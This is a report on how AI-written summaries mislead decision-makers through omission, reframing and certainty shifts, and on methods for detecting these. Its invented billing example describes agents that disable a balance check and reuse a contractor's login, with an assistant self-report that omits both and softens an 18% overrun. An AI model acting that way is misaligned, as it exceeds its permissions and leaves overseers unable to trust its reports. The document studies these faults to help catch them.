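# Framing and Omission in AI-Generated Summaries Given to Decision-Makers

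## How a summary comes between a record and a decision

An AI-generated summary is a short account of a longer record, such as a set of board papers, a legal file or another program's activity log, written by a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to produce more). Decision-makers have long relied on summaries. Officials write briefs for ministers, and company secretaries write cover notes for directors who may read nothing else. Language models now write a growing share of these summaries, and in some settings the system that did the work also writes the account of it. A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. It may leave out facts that would bear on the decision (omission), or its wording, order and emphasis may change how the reader judges the same facts (framing).

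In this report, the *principal* is the person or body that the work is done for and that decides what happens next. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out work with many steps, for instance by editing files or running programs. The *assistant* is the AI system that summarises the work for the principal or answers questions about it. When the agent is also the assistant, its account is a *self-report*. The *provider* is the company that trains, configures and supplies the assistant. The *source record* is the documents, logs or data that the assistant summarises.

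### Why the principal reads the summary

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes how software developers usually work with coding agents. A developer hands a task to an agent, does something else, and comes back to a message about edited files and passing tests. The developer reads the message, perhaps glances at some of the changes, and moves on. The size of the record may explain why few people do more. The public corpus the two researchers analysed contains 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a test) and nearly 2.7 million turns of transcript, or about 60 actions and 460 turns per session on average. They also point out that research on trust in older automation assumed a designer had chosen what the operator would see, whereas an agent's closing message comes from the same process whose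 behaviour it describes.

Looking things up in the record is slow. In a test for *AgentGUI* (2026), which presents a new interface for following agents, eight participants answered questions about what an agent had done. They took an average of 145 seconds per question with an existing viewer and 90 seconds with the new one. At the slower rate, looking up ten facts would take about 24 minutes. The participants were also given the questions, whereas a principal who returns to finished work must first think of what to ask. *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who hand long analyses to agents, identifies evaluating work they did not monitor as their core difficulty.

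Some of the work that people let an agent do unmonitored will have involved judgment. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, which changes the population the analysis represents, and of one that changes the criterion for scoring results, which can alter the conclusion of the research. Either choice may be reasonable, but the person who will put their name to the result would still want to know about it.

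Company directors also use AI to summarise documents. Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026), in *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, surveyed board members in January and February 2026 and found that 40% of those who use AI in board work have it pre-read and summarise the board papers. Respondents chose themselves, and the researchers treat their adoption figures as an upper bound. In the United States, 82% of 104 public-company directors surveyed had used generative AI in board work over the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025, according to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*. That figure covers any use, not just summaries, and the institute that co-ran the survey belongs to a company that sells board software.

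Deloitte surveyed corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff for *Board use of AI* (2026), and 71% of those at public companies could not tell whether their directors had used AI for meeting work. Only 8% reported that their company expects directors to have a human review AI output or check it against sources. Someone who compiles a board pack may therefore not know whether the directors will read the pack itself or a chatbot's summary of it.

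### An invented example

A company uses a system of AI agents to move 1,200 customer accounts to new billing software. When the work is nearly over, the principal must decide whether to switch off the old system. The source record holds ten facts:

1. 1,188 accounts have moved.
2. The work is on schedule.
3. 38 accounts failed once, and the agents redid them.
4. The cost is 18% over plan.
5. 12 accounts are still failing.
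6. The agents switched off the balance check for 200 accounts after it timed out.
7. Two customers received a double charge.
8. Both have had a refund.
9. An agent reused a contractor's login.
10. The licence for the old system ends in 30 days.

The assistant's summary reads: "99% complete, on schedule, failures retried, costs slightly above plan."

All of this is true, apart from the arguable word "slightly", and 1,188 out of 1,200 is 99%. A principal who had all ten facts would probably still keep the old system running for now. Twelve customers have no working account in the new system, and nobody has confirmed that the balances of another 200 survived the move. The old system is the natural place to find the figures for that comparison. The licence deadline leaves a month to repair the twelve accounts and rerun the check. The contractor's login has little to do with switching anything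 off, but it matters a lot to whoever is responsible for security. A checker could score the summary by counting how many of the ten facts it includes, with or without weighting them by importance. The weights would depend on which decision the principal faces.

### Four faults

*Omission* is the absence of a fact that would bear on the decision. Every summary drops most of its source, so absence alone is no fault, and something has to settle which facts belonged. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026), a study of models that summarise across languages, settles it with a reference summary. The study extracts the factual entities from the source, from the reference and from the model's own summary, and defines the omitted ones as

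$E_{\text{omit}} = E_{\text{ref}} \setminus E_{\text{gen}}$,

that is, everything in the reference that is missing from the generated text. Its counterpart for invented content ("hallucination", in the field's vocabulary) is

$E_{\text{hall}} = E_{\text{gen}} \setminus (E_{\text{src}} \cup E_{\text{ref}})$,

everything in the generated text that appears in neither the source nor the reference. The definition is easy to compute, but a fact that the writer of the reference also dropped can never count as an omission. For a principal the decision itself makes a better standard: would the fact change what the principal does, or when?

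A *certainty shift* is a change in the strength of a claim between the record and the summary. *InFi-Check* (2026), a work on checking model output against its sources, gives an example. The original sentence forecasts that 2023 "should still reach the $9 billion" in domestic film takings that the industry hoped for, while the altered version says 2023 "reached" it. The altered sentence might turn out to be correct, but the source did not establish it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a list of ten error types for judging summaries of financial text, with separate categories for dropped qualifiers, over-generalisation and invented detail. The list classes all ten as hallucination, but it is more useful to treat certainty shifts separately, since a checker who searches the record for the claim will find it there in a weaker or stronger form.

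The billing summary contains a shift of this kind, because "complete" is a stronger word than "moved". If the balance check ran on every account outside the group of 200, then between 988 and 1,000 accounts (82 or 83% of the total) have both moved and gone through the check. A shift can also weaken a claim. "Some accounts may need attention" is true but much weaker than "12 accounts are still failing".

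*Reframing* keeps the facts the same but changes their wording, order or emphasis in a way that can change the judgment. For example, an overrun of 18% becomes "slightly above plan". *Fabrication* adds something that the record does not contain. For example, the assistant might add "all balances verified".

The first three faults can all occur in a summary whose every sentence is true. Omitting a fact adds no false sentence, and reframing a fact doesn't make it false. A certainty shift may weaken a claim, which keeps it true, or strengthen a claim that happens to be true in its stronger form. A reader who checks each sentence against the record will therefore catch most fabrications and some certainty shifts, but will miss omissions entirely.

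Checking a summary sentence by sentence also misses the links it implies between facts. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) gives the example of a news summary that keeps every quoted fact but adds a relationship among them that changes whom readers blame. Suppose the billing summary had read "An agent reused a contractor's login, and 12 accounts are still failing." The record contains both facts but not the link that most readers would draw between them.

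### Framing in the psychology of choice

The standard account of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which defines a decision frame as the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies associated with a choice. The frame depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the decision-maker's norms, habits and character.

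Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, which is the same as A, 400 people would die. Under programme D, which is the same as B, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

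| Wording | Respondents | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 155 | 22% | 78% |

Changing the wording cut support for the certain outcome by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by supposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit counts for less than the one before. If $v$ is the value of an outcome, saving 200 lives is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, or $v(200) > \tfrac{1}{3}v(600)$, which favours the certain rescue. Similarly, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, or $v(-400) < \tfrac{2}{3}v(-600)$, which favours the gamble. The wording determines which calculation people make because it sets the reference point. When shops in the United States wanted to pass on the cost of card payments, the card industry asked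 them to call the price difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. The prices would have been the same, but people mind giving up a discount less than paying an extra charge.

Tversky and Kahneman call such effects "large and systematic, although by no means universal". Most of their respondents were students, but they saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Chandramouli and Gernand note in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) that other researchers have since repeated the result many times, and that the size of the effect depends on the design of the task. Tversky and Kahneman do not call people who go along with a frame irrational, since working out the alternatives takes effort, but they report that people are normally unaware that another frame exists and would wish their preferences not to depend on the frame.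 Readers of AI summaries seem no better at noticing such influence. In an experiment for *First Impressions* (2026), the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such.

Later work on framing gave mixed results, and Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, put this down to researchers using one word for different things. They separate three kinds:

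- *Risky-choice framing* is the kind in the disease problem. It affects how willing people are to take a risk.
- *Attribute framing* describes one feature of a thing in positive or negative terms and affects how people rate the thing.
- *Goal framing* presents an action through the benefit of taking it or the harm of not taking it, as when a leaflet on flu vaccination stresses either protection or illness. It affects how persuasive the message is.

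All three kinds of framing can appear in a summary of the billing project. "99% complete" is an attribute frame, and the same fact could be worded as "1% incomplete". "Switching off now saves a licence renewal" is a goal frame. An assistant that compared the certain cost of another month on the old system with some chance of losing balances would be presenting a risky choice, and would have to word it in terms of gains or losses.

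Framing may influence people less when they have direct experience of what is being described. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth had people rate ground beef labeled "75% lean" or "25% fat". The first label brought better ratings, but the gap narrowed once people had tasted the meat. Chandramouli and Gernand offer weaker evidence of a similar effect from 198 students who could open cards with further details before choosing. Choices in the gain and loss scenarios differed by 19 points when students had opened at most one card, but showed no clear difference when they had opened more. However, the students decided how many cards to open and always saw the gain scenarios first, so the study cannot show that opening more cards reduced the framing effect. If reading further does reduce it, decision-makers who see only a summary miss that benefit.

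### Equivalent wordings and selective emphasis

The two wordings in the disease problem are equivalent because anyone who knows that 600 lives are at stake can work out either from the other. Much of what people call framing in summaries instead involves choosing among different facts. An assistant might open with the schedule and put the failing accounts in the last line, or mention the 38 repaired accounts and leave out the 12 broken ones. A reader told only "failures retried" cannot work out that 12 accounts are still failing. The experiments on equivalent wordings are therefore weak evidence of how far selective emphasis moves people, and the 50-point gap is not an estimate of its effect. Selective emphasis can also amount to omission, since a reader who stops at the first paragraph won't see a fact deep in an appendix.

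Framing and omission are easy to confuse. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to change only the framing of decision problems while keeping the facts, and found that language models changed their decision in 28.6% of cases on average. The frame accounts for only part of that figure, because plain paraphrases with no deliberate frame also changed many decisions. Across three small models, rewordings that appealed to particular values changed 36 to 47% of decisions, against 18 to 22% for paraphrases. One rewording turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". They count this as the same facts framed differently, but the second version leaves out the harm, and its reader could not recover it.

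"99% complete" has a little of this problem as well. It is equivalent to "1% incomplete", and both would also be true if the twelve remaining accounts had not been tried yet. In fact, the twelve have been tried and are failing, and the principal needs to know this before switching off the old system.

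## Finding what a summary leaves out

A principal who checked every sentence of the billing summary against the agents' log would still not learn that the agents had disabled the balance check for 200 accounts, because no sentence mentions balances. To find the gap, the principal would have to read the log, decide which entries matter for switching off the old system, and look for each one in the summary, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

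*For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, describes the same difficulty for clinicians who edit the drafts, because they have to notice what is missing, whereas other errors are visible on the page. Most research on omissions comes from medicine, where language models already write many notes and summaries and a missing allergy can do serious harm.

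### Why automated reviewers miss omissions

Automated checks of AI-written clinical notes usually rely on a second language model, known as a judge, which reads the consultation transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can find omissions, using 500 pairs of notes built from acted or invented consultations. One note in each pair included every fact on a list drawn from the transcript. The other was a copy with one planted error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower than the complete note, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 0.5.

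Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Real use is harder, because a hospital has one note and no error-free version to compare it with. Judges that gave a yes/no verdict on both accuracy and completeness flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes.

Changing the instructions did little. One judge already in commercial use had a line in its prompt instructing it that omissions are not errors, and deleting the line brought no improvement. Instructing the judge to report omissions raised the share it caught from 13% to 26%, but it still flagged 12% of complete notes. Neither taking eight votes instead of one nor automatically rewriting the prompt produced a usable detector. A judge from a second model family did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions while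 flagging 2% of complete notes, but it too was far better at spotting added or altered facts than omissions.

Fox and colleagues attribute this to the question "Is anything missing?", which gives the model nothing to check. They draw on *AbsenceBench* (2025), which gave models an original document and an edited version side by side. The models found inserted text easily, but their scores fell by 57% on average when they had to find deletions. The suggested cause is that attention, the mechanism these models use to relate one piece of text to another, has no text to relate to in a gap.

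People miss omissions too, though perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. In a study described in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained planted errors, either factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the errors adequately, and they sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edit. Fox and colleagues interpret the results as showing that physicians caught a quarter to a third of each kind of error. The study is only a rough guide because it had four planted errors and tested message replies, not summaries, but it suggests that a human signature on a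 summary is weak evidence that the summary is complete.

### Listing, weighting and checking

The remedy is to replace the open question with many small ones that have definite answers:

1. List the facts in the source record, one per line. Whoever makes the list should work from the record alone, because the summary would draw their attention to the facts it mentions.
2. Give each fact a weight according to how much it bears on the decision.
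3. Look for each fact in the summary and mark it present or absent.

Coverage is then the weight of the facts present as a share of the total weight,

$C = \dfrac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$,

where $w_i$ is the weight of fact $i$, and $p_i$ is 1 if the summary includes the fact and 0 if it does not.

The billing summary mentions four of the ten facts: the accounts moved, the schedule, the repaired failures and the cost. With equal weights, its coverage is 40%. For the decision to switch off the old system, suppose the disabled balance check has a weight of 5, the 12 failing accounts have a weight of 3, and the other eight facts have a weight of 1 each. The four facts in the summary then account for 4 of the 16 total points, so its coverage falls to 25%.

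The checker also needs a rule for vague mentions. "Slightly above plan" reveals an overrun but not its size, 18%, and "failures retried" gives no number. If each got half a mark, coverage would be 30% with equal weights and 19% with the decision weights. Coverage scores are comparable only if they use the same rule.

A weighted score shows differences that a plain count misses. If the assistant replaced "on schedule" with "balance check off for 200 accounts", the equal-weight score would stay at 40%, but the weighted score would double to 50%.

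Even a weighted score is a poor way to flag a serious omission. Suppose a longer summary included everything except the disabled check. Its coverage would be 90% with equal weights and 69% with the decision weights, but it would still lack the fact most likely to stop the switch-off. Fox and colleagues had this problem when they averaged their fact-by-fact checks. Complete notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Flagging a note if any critical fact was absent worked better. On a held-out set of notes, this rule caught 20.6% of omissions, compared with 7.6% for a cut-off on the average with the same false alarm rate.

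Coverage is therefore more useful for comparing assistants, or one assistant's summaries over time, than for approving a single summary. Before making a decision, the principal needs a list of the heavily weighted facts that the summary omits, which has two entries for the billing project.

### Who sets the weights

The same summary can be adequate for one decision and useless for another:

| Decision | Weights | Included | Coverage |
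|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 1 for every fact | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Switch off the old system | 5 for the disabled check, 3 for the failing accounts, 1 for the rest | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Review access security | 5 for the contractor's login, 1 for the rest | 4 of 14 | 29% |
| Approve the extra spending | 5 for the cost, 1 for the rest | 8 of 14 | 57% |

The principal usually doesn't know the facts, and whoever does may not know what the principal has to decide. To get around this, the principal can write down, before reading any summary, what would change the decision. For the billing project, the criteria might be "any customer without a working account" and "any check that did not run". Someone else, or another model, can then check the list of facts for anything that meets them.

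Some evidence suggests that written criteria help graders agree on which details are important. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of the same details without guidance, the models agreed barely more than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A different pair of models using a written rubric reached 0.662, but they graded a different set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

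Even when models agree with each other, the person responsible may not agree with them. A physician on the research team graded ten facts that the system had called critical and missing. The physician called one of them critical when grading blind, and six after a second look with more context. The physician considered all ten clinically relevant, so the disagreement was about how important they were, and the rule for raising an alarm depends on that importance.

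Weights can also be learned from past practice. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions with summaries written by clinicians. They used a language model to label each of 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes according to whether its content appeared in the clinician's summary. They then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would include for a new patient. Nobody has to assign weights by hand, but the weights also reflect what clinicians habitually leave out, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation. The method needs thousands of past summaries of the same kind, which don't exist for a one-off decision such as switching off a billing system.

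It would be unwise to let the assistant that wrote the summary choose the weights. If it left out the balance check as a minor detail, it will probably also give the check a low weight, and the score will barely reflect the omission.

### How much the automated checks recover

Fox and colleagues turned the three steps into an automated pipeline. One model call lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. Another removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by severity. The pipeline then checks whether each fact is in the note, and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. They also tested a cheaper version, in which the judge lists the facts and checks them one by one in response to a single long prompt. This prompt came from an automatic search for better prompts, and it worked only once the judge could reason at length.

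| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Score out of ten, combined from eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline, any critical fact absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and then checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both of the new methods beat the ordinary judges, but both still miss most omissions. If 150 of every 1,000 notes lacked a fact, the pipeline would flag about 37 of them, along with 23 complete notes. Of the 940 notes without a flag, 113 would still have an omission, so the absence of a flag would lower a reader's estimate of the risk only from 15% to 12%. A flag is more informative, particularly from the pipeline, which names the missing fact. The single prompt returns only a score, but it cost less than 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the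 pipeline.

Most of the improvement came from asking about each fact separately. An ordinary judge's score for telling a flawed note from its twin rose from 0.570 to 0.634 when it was given the finished list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Asking it for a separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact raised that to 0.786. Anyone who gives a person or a model a checklist should therefore ask for an answer on every line.

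Listing facts has the opposite weakness to ordinary judges. A fabrication doesn't remove anything from the list, so the pipeline's coverage score was poor at detecting added or altered content (0.661, against up to 0.94 for the ordinary judges). To catch both kinds of error, a reader needs to check the summary's claims against the record and look for facts in the record that the summary leaves out.

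The methods also failed when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but still appeared elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four. In 55 of the 61 such pairs that the researchers built, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a reader who went straight to the usual section would miss it.

Both methods gave less clear results on 261 notes written by three commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes in which a panel of models had verified an omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the panel had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified the same missing fact as the panel in 34 of 45 cases.

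The work is a preprint by a company that sells evaluation tools and designed the pipeline itself. The physician who validated the judges' findings is one of the researchers, and nobody outside the team has confirmed that clinicians would object to the planted omissions. The team has published the pairs and prompts, so others can test this.

Lin and colleagues did ask clinicians whether the missing facts mattered. For a record with sentences $\mathcal{S}$ and a generated summary $\hat{B}$, their system returns

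$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \text{TopK}(\mathcal{S}; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{ s \in \mathcal{S} : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0 \}$.

The method takes the $K$ sentences that the trained model ranks as most important (100 in the paper), has a language model check each against the summary, and keeps those whose content is missing. This costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary and takes under 20 seconds. Longer records don't require more calls to the language model, because the number of checks is fixed.

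Two board-certified clinicians reviewed omissions from summaries generated for 25 admissions. They saw the ten highest-ranked omissions from OmitEHR and the ten from a pipeline in which a language model judged importance, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.32 from the other pipeline. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 from OmitEHR and 0.68 from the other pipeline. The drop from 5.64 to 2.84 when both clinicians had to agree shows again how much the count depends on who decides what matters.

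Many of the flagged omissions were real, but the study did not measure what share of all omissions the system found. That would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. In a separate test, the 100 top-ranked sentences included only 52% of those that count as important under the researchers' labels, so many important sentences never reach the check. The reviewers also saw a short AI-written explanation beside each candidate, and the study included no decoys to test how readily they would confirm a false omission.

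Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, take a different approach, which does not involve asking a model for its opinion. They alter one fact in the record and measure whether the existing summary becomes less probable. Language models assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For a summary $S$ with $T$ tokens and a source record $X$, the average log-probability is

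$\ell(S \mid X) = \dfrac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$.

If $X_{\text{CF}}$ is the same record with fact $f$ replaced by a plausible alternative, the method computes

$\Delta(S; f) = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X_{\text{CF}})$.

A large positive $\Delta$ suggests that the summary depends on the fact, and a value near zero suggests that the summary omits it. Changing the billing log to say that 700 accounts had moved would make "99% complete" much less probable. Changing it to say that the balance check ran for every account should hardly affect the summary's probability, because none of the summary's words depend on the check.

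The three researchers tested this on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included a given fact and the other left it out. They averaged the effect of up to three replacements per fact. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the method rates a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 across four open-weight models, while the best method that only compared texts scored 0.640.

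However, part of the signal comes from wording rather than meaning. With a single replacement, the method scored 0.713 to 0.779, but this fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 once Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning. The method could provide a second opinion on a handful of critical facts, but someone has to choose those facts first.

### How common omissions are

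*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analyses feedback from physicians at UC San Diego Health who tried a summary tool built into their patient record system. Ten physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and fabricated or wrong information 5 times. One summary omitted that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it summarised.

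The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output together, so it could sometimes include only two notes. Physicians complained about such technical limits 27 times. Current models accept much longer inputs, so some of these omissions would probably not recur, but longer inputs don't eliminate omissions. Lin and colleagues generated their summaries with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model, and both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25.

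Omissions were more common than fabrications in all of the studies below, but the size of the gap depends on what researchers count. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In an evaluation of 100 emergency department summaries, 47% omitted relevant information and 42% contained fabrications. Kahl and colleagues cite a study of 450 clinical notes with an omission rate of 3.45% and a fabrication rate of 1.47%. These figures can't be compared directly, since the 47% counts every summary with at least one omission, while the audits report omissions as a share of all errors.

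People don't necessarily write more complete summaries than AI. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven primary care doctors invented 70 patient records, each with ten consultations. A different doctor and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three doctors rated each summary. They rated the AI summaries better at not omitting important information, but slightly preferred the doctors' summaries overall, by 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10. The raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous material in 92% of cases for doctors and 41% for the AI.

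This is compatible with the other findings, because omission can be the most common fault in AI summaries while human writers omit even more. Fox and colleagues found support for this when they checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. A clinician's own note is therefore a poor standard for judging an AI summary. The doctors in the comparison had also summarised short, tidy records, so the comparison is weak evidence about hospital files that run to hundreds of notes.

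The ratings also have limits. The raters had co-written the study, and they guessed correctly in 90% of cases whether a doctor or the AI had written the summary. They could have favoured their colleagues, which would make the AI's advantage on omissions larger than it looks, but they could equally have assumed that a machine is thorough. They had access to the full record, but they gave an overall opinion on omissions and did not check the summary fact by fact. The doctors who wrote the summaries took a median of seven minutes to read a record, and at that pace a rater would have needed about three and a half hours to read their 30 records.

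Ratings by people who don't have the record can show much less. They can judge whether a summary is clear, and may notice that it lacks something every such summary should contain, such as a patient's allergies, but they can't notice the omission of a fact they don't know about. Even when raters have the notes, a favourable rating can hide gaps. At UC San Diego Health, physicians rated some summaries as positive and then criticised them in the comments.

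## Finding where a summary changes strength or tone

A summary can include a fact and still mislead about it. If an inspection report warns that a pipe may fail within two years and the summary says that it will, anyone scoring coverage would mark the fact as present. The principal therefore also has to compare the summary's important claims with the source record, checking for changes in scope (who and what a claim covers, and for how long), certainty, severity or sentiment (how positive or negative it sounds).

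| Change | Record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Certainty | A lung disease is one possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray | The lung disease explains the finding |
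| Severity | Moderate aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) | Severe aortic stenosis |
| Sentiment | A tablet is fun, fast, light and attractive, but it has too little storage and the buyer is returning it | The tablet has good apps, but its storage, connection and battery are poor and the buyer is returning it |

The dulaglutide summary is by LLaMA 3.3 70B, one of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. The summary omits the doses and the 26-week duration, and it adds the word "safe", which has no equivalent in the study's concluding sentence. A committee deciding whether to fund the drug for years would want to know that the trial result covers six months.

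The X-ray example comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, a study of how models change the certainty of what they rewrite. A small model, Qwen3 8B, dropped the radiologist's hedge. A doctor who relied on its version might start treating the lung disease too early.

The stenosis example is invented. Doctors usually monitor a moderately narrowed valve and consider replacing a severely narrowed one, so changing a single word could change the plan. Changes in severity are often the easiest to spot by hand, because hospitals, auditors and engineers tend to use fixed grades or numbers.

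The tablet review is harder to judge. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) uses its summary as an example of a change in tone, because another model classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative. The summary does leave out some of the praise, but the buyer returned the tablet, so a fair reader could call the summary accurate.

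Whoever compares the two passages should see them together, without knowing which is the original. Belem and colleagues found that classifiers scoring each text's certainty separately gave almost everything a high score. They got better results by showing a model both texts as "A" and "B", asking which sounded more certain, and then repeating the question with the order reversed.

### Broader claims than the source makes

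Peters and Chin-Yee measured changes in scope in 4,900 summaries written by ten models. The source texts were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals, and 100 full-length clinical articles. Four of the models were in wide use in early 2024, and the researchers tested the other six, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025.

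Two coders classified each text as generalised if its account of the results contained at least one of the following:

- a generic statement, which describes a whole category without giving a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a claim in the present tense, since the past tense limits a result to the people studied
- a recommendation to do something, as opposed to a description of a result.

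A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The main measure is the difference between the number of generalised summaries, $G_{\text{sum}}$, and the number of generalised originals, $G_{\text{orig}}$, as a share of the $N$ originals:

$O = \dfrac{G_{\text{sum}} - G_{\text{orig}}}{N}$.

For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, so $O$ is 45%. Because $O$ is a net figure, opposite errors cancel out. Claude 2 scored about zero even though it broadened 5% of all 200 abstracts and narrowed 6.5%.

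The table shows $O$ on the medical abstracts for the six models that received all three versions of the request:

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

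The 26–73% range in Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract comes from the first three rows. Claude models did best overall and did not differ significantly from the originals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had an $O$ of 20% and the test included only 100 abstracts.

Five of the six models generalised more when asked for accuracy. Across all the models, the odds of a generalised summary were 1.9 times as high with the instruction not to introduce inaccuracies as with the plain request. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that the instruction doesn't mention scope. A model can turn "reduced deaths in this trial" into "reduces deaths" without writing anything most people would call inaccurate.

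The researchers compared the models' summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a summary being generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the experts. Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, if 20% of the experts' summaries had been generalised, it would correspond to 55% of the models' summaries, not five times as many. The experts had little reason to exaggerate, and university press offices might compare less well with the models.

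### When a broad summary is good enough

Peters and Chin-Yee concede that broad claims are often useful. Science depends on generalising from samples, the public wants to know what a result means for people today, and a generic sentence is easier to read than a list of conditions. They used the original text as the standard, reasoning that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked the model to extend the findings. They did not check whether the broader claims were true.

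So some of the changes they counted are harmless. One study reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee does not significantly increase them. This change of tense would affect few readers' decisions.

A more useful test for a principal is whether the broader wording covers a case that the record leaves out. The dulaglutide summary's broader scope hardly matters to someone treating a young patient for six months at one of the tested doses, but it matters a lot to someone planning years of treatment or a different dose. The model usually has no information about which of these people will read the summary, so it has no way to determine whether a condition is safe to drop.

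Broad wording also affects what readers believe. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic statement, in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated the generic versions as applying to more people, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted generic statements more narrowly than laypeople did. An expert may therefore write "statins reduce the risk" with limits in mind that a lay director would not infer.

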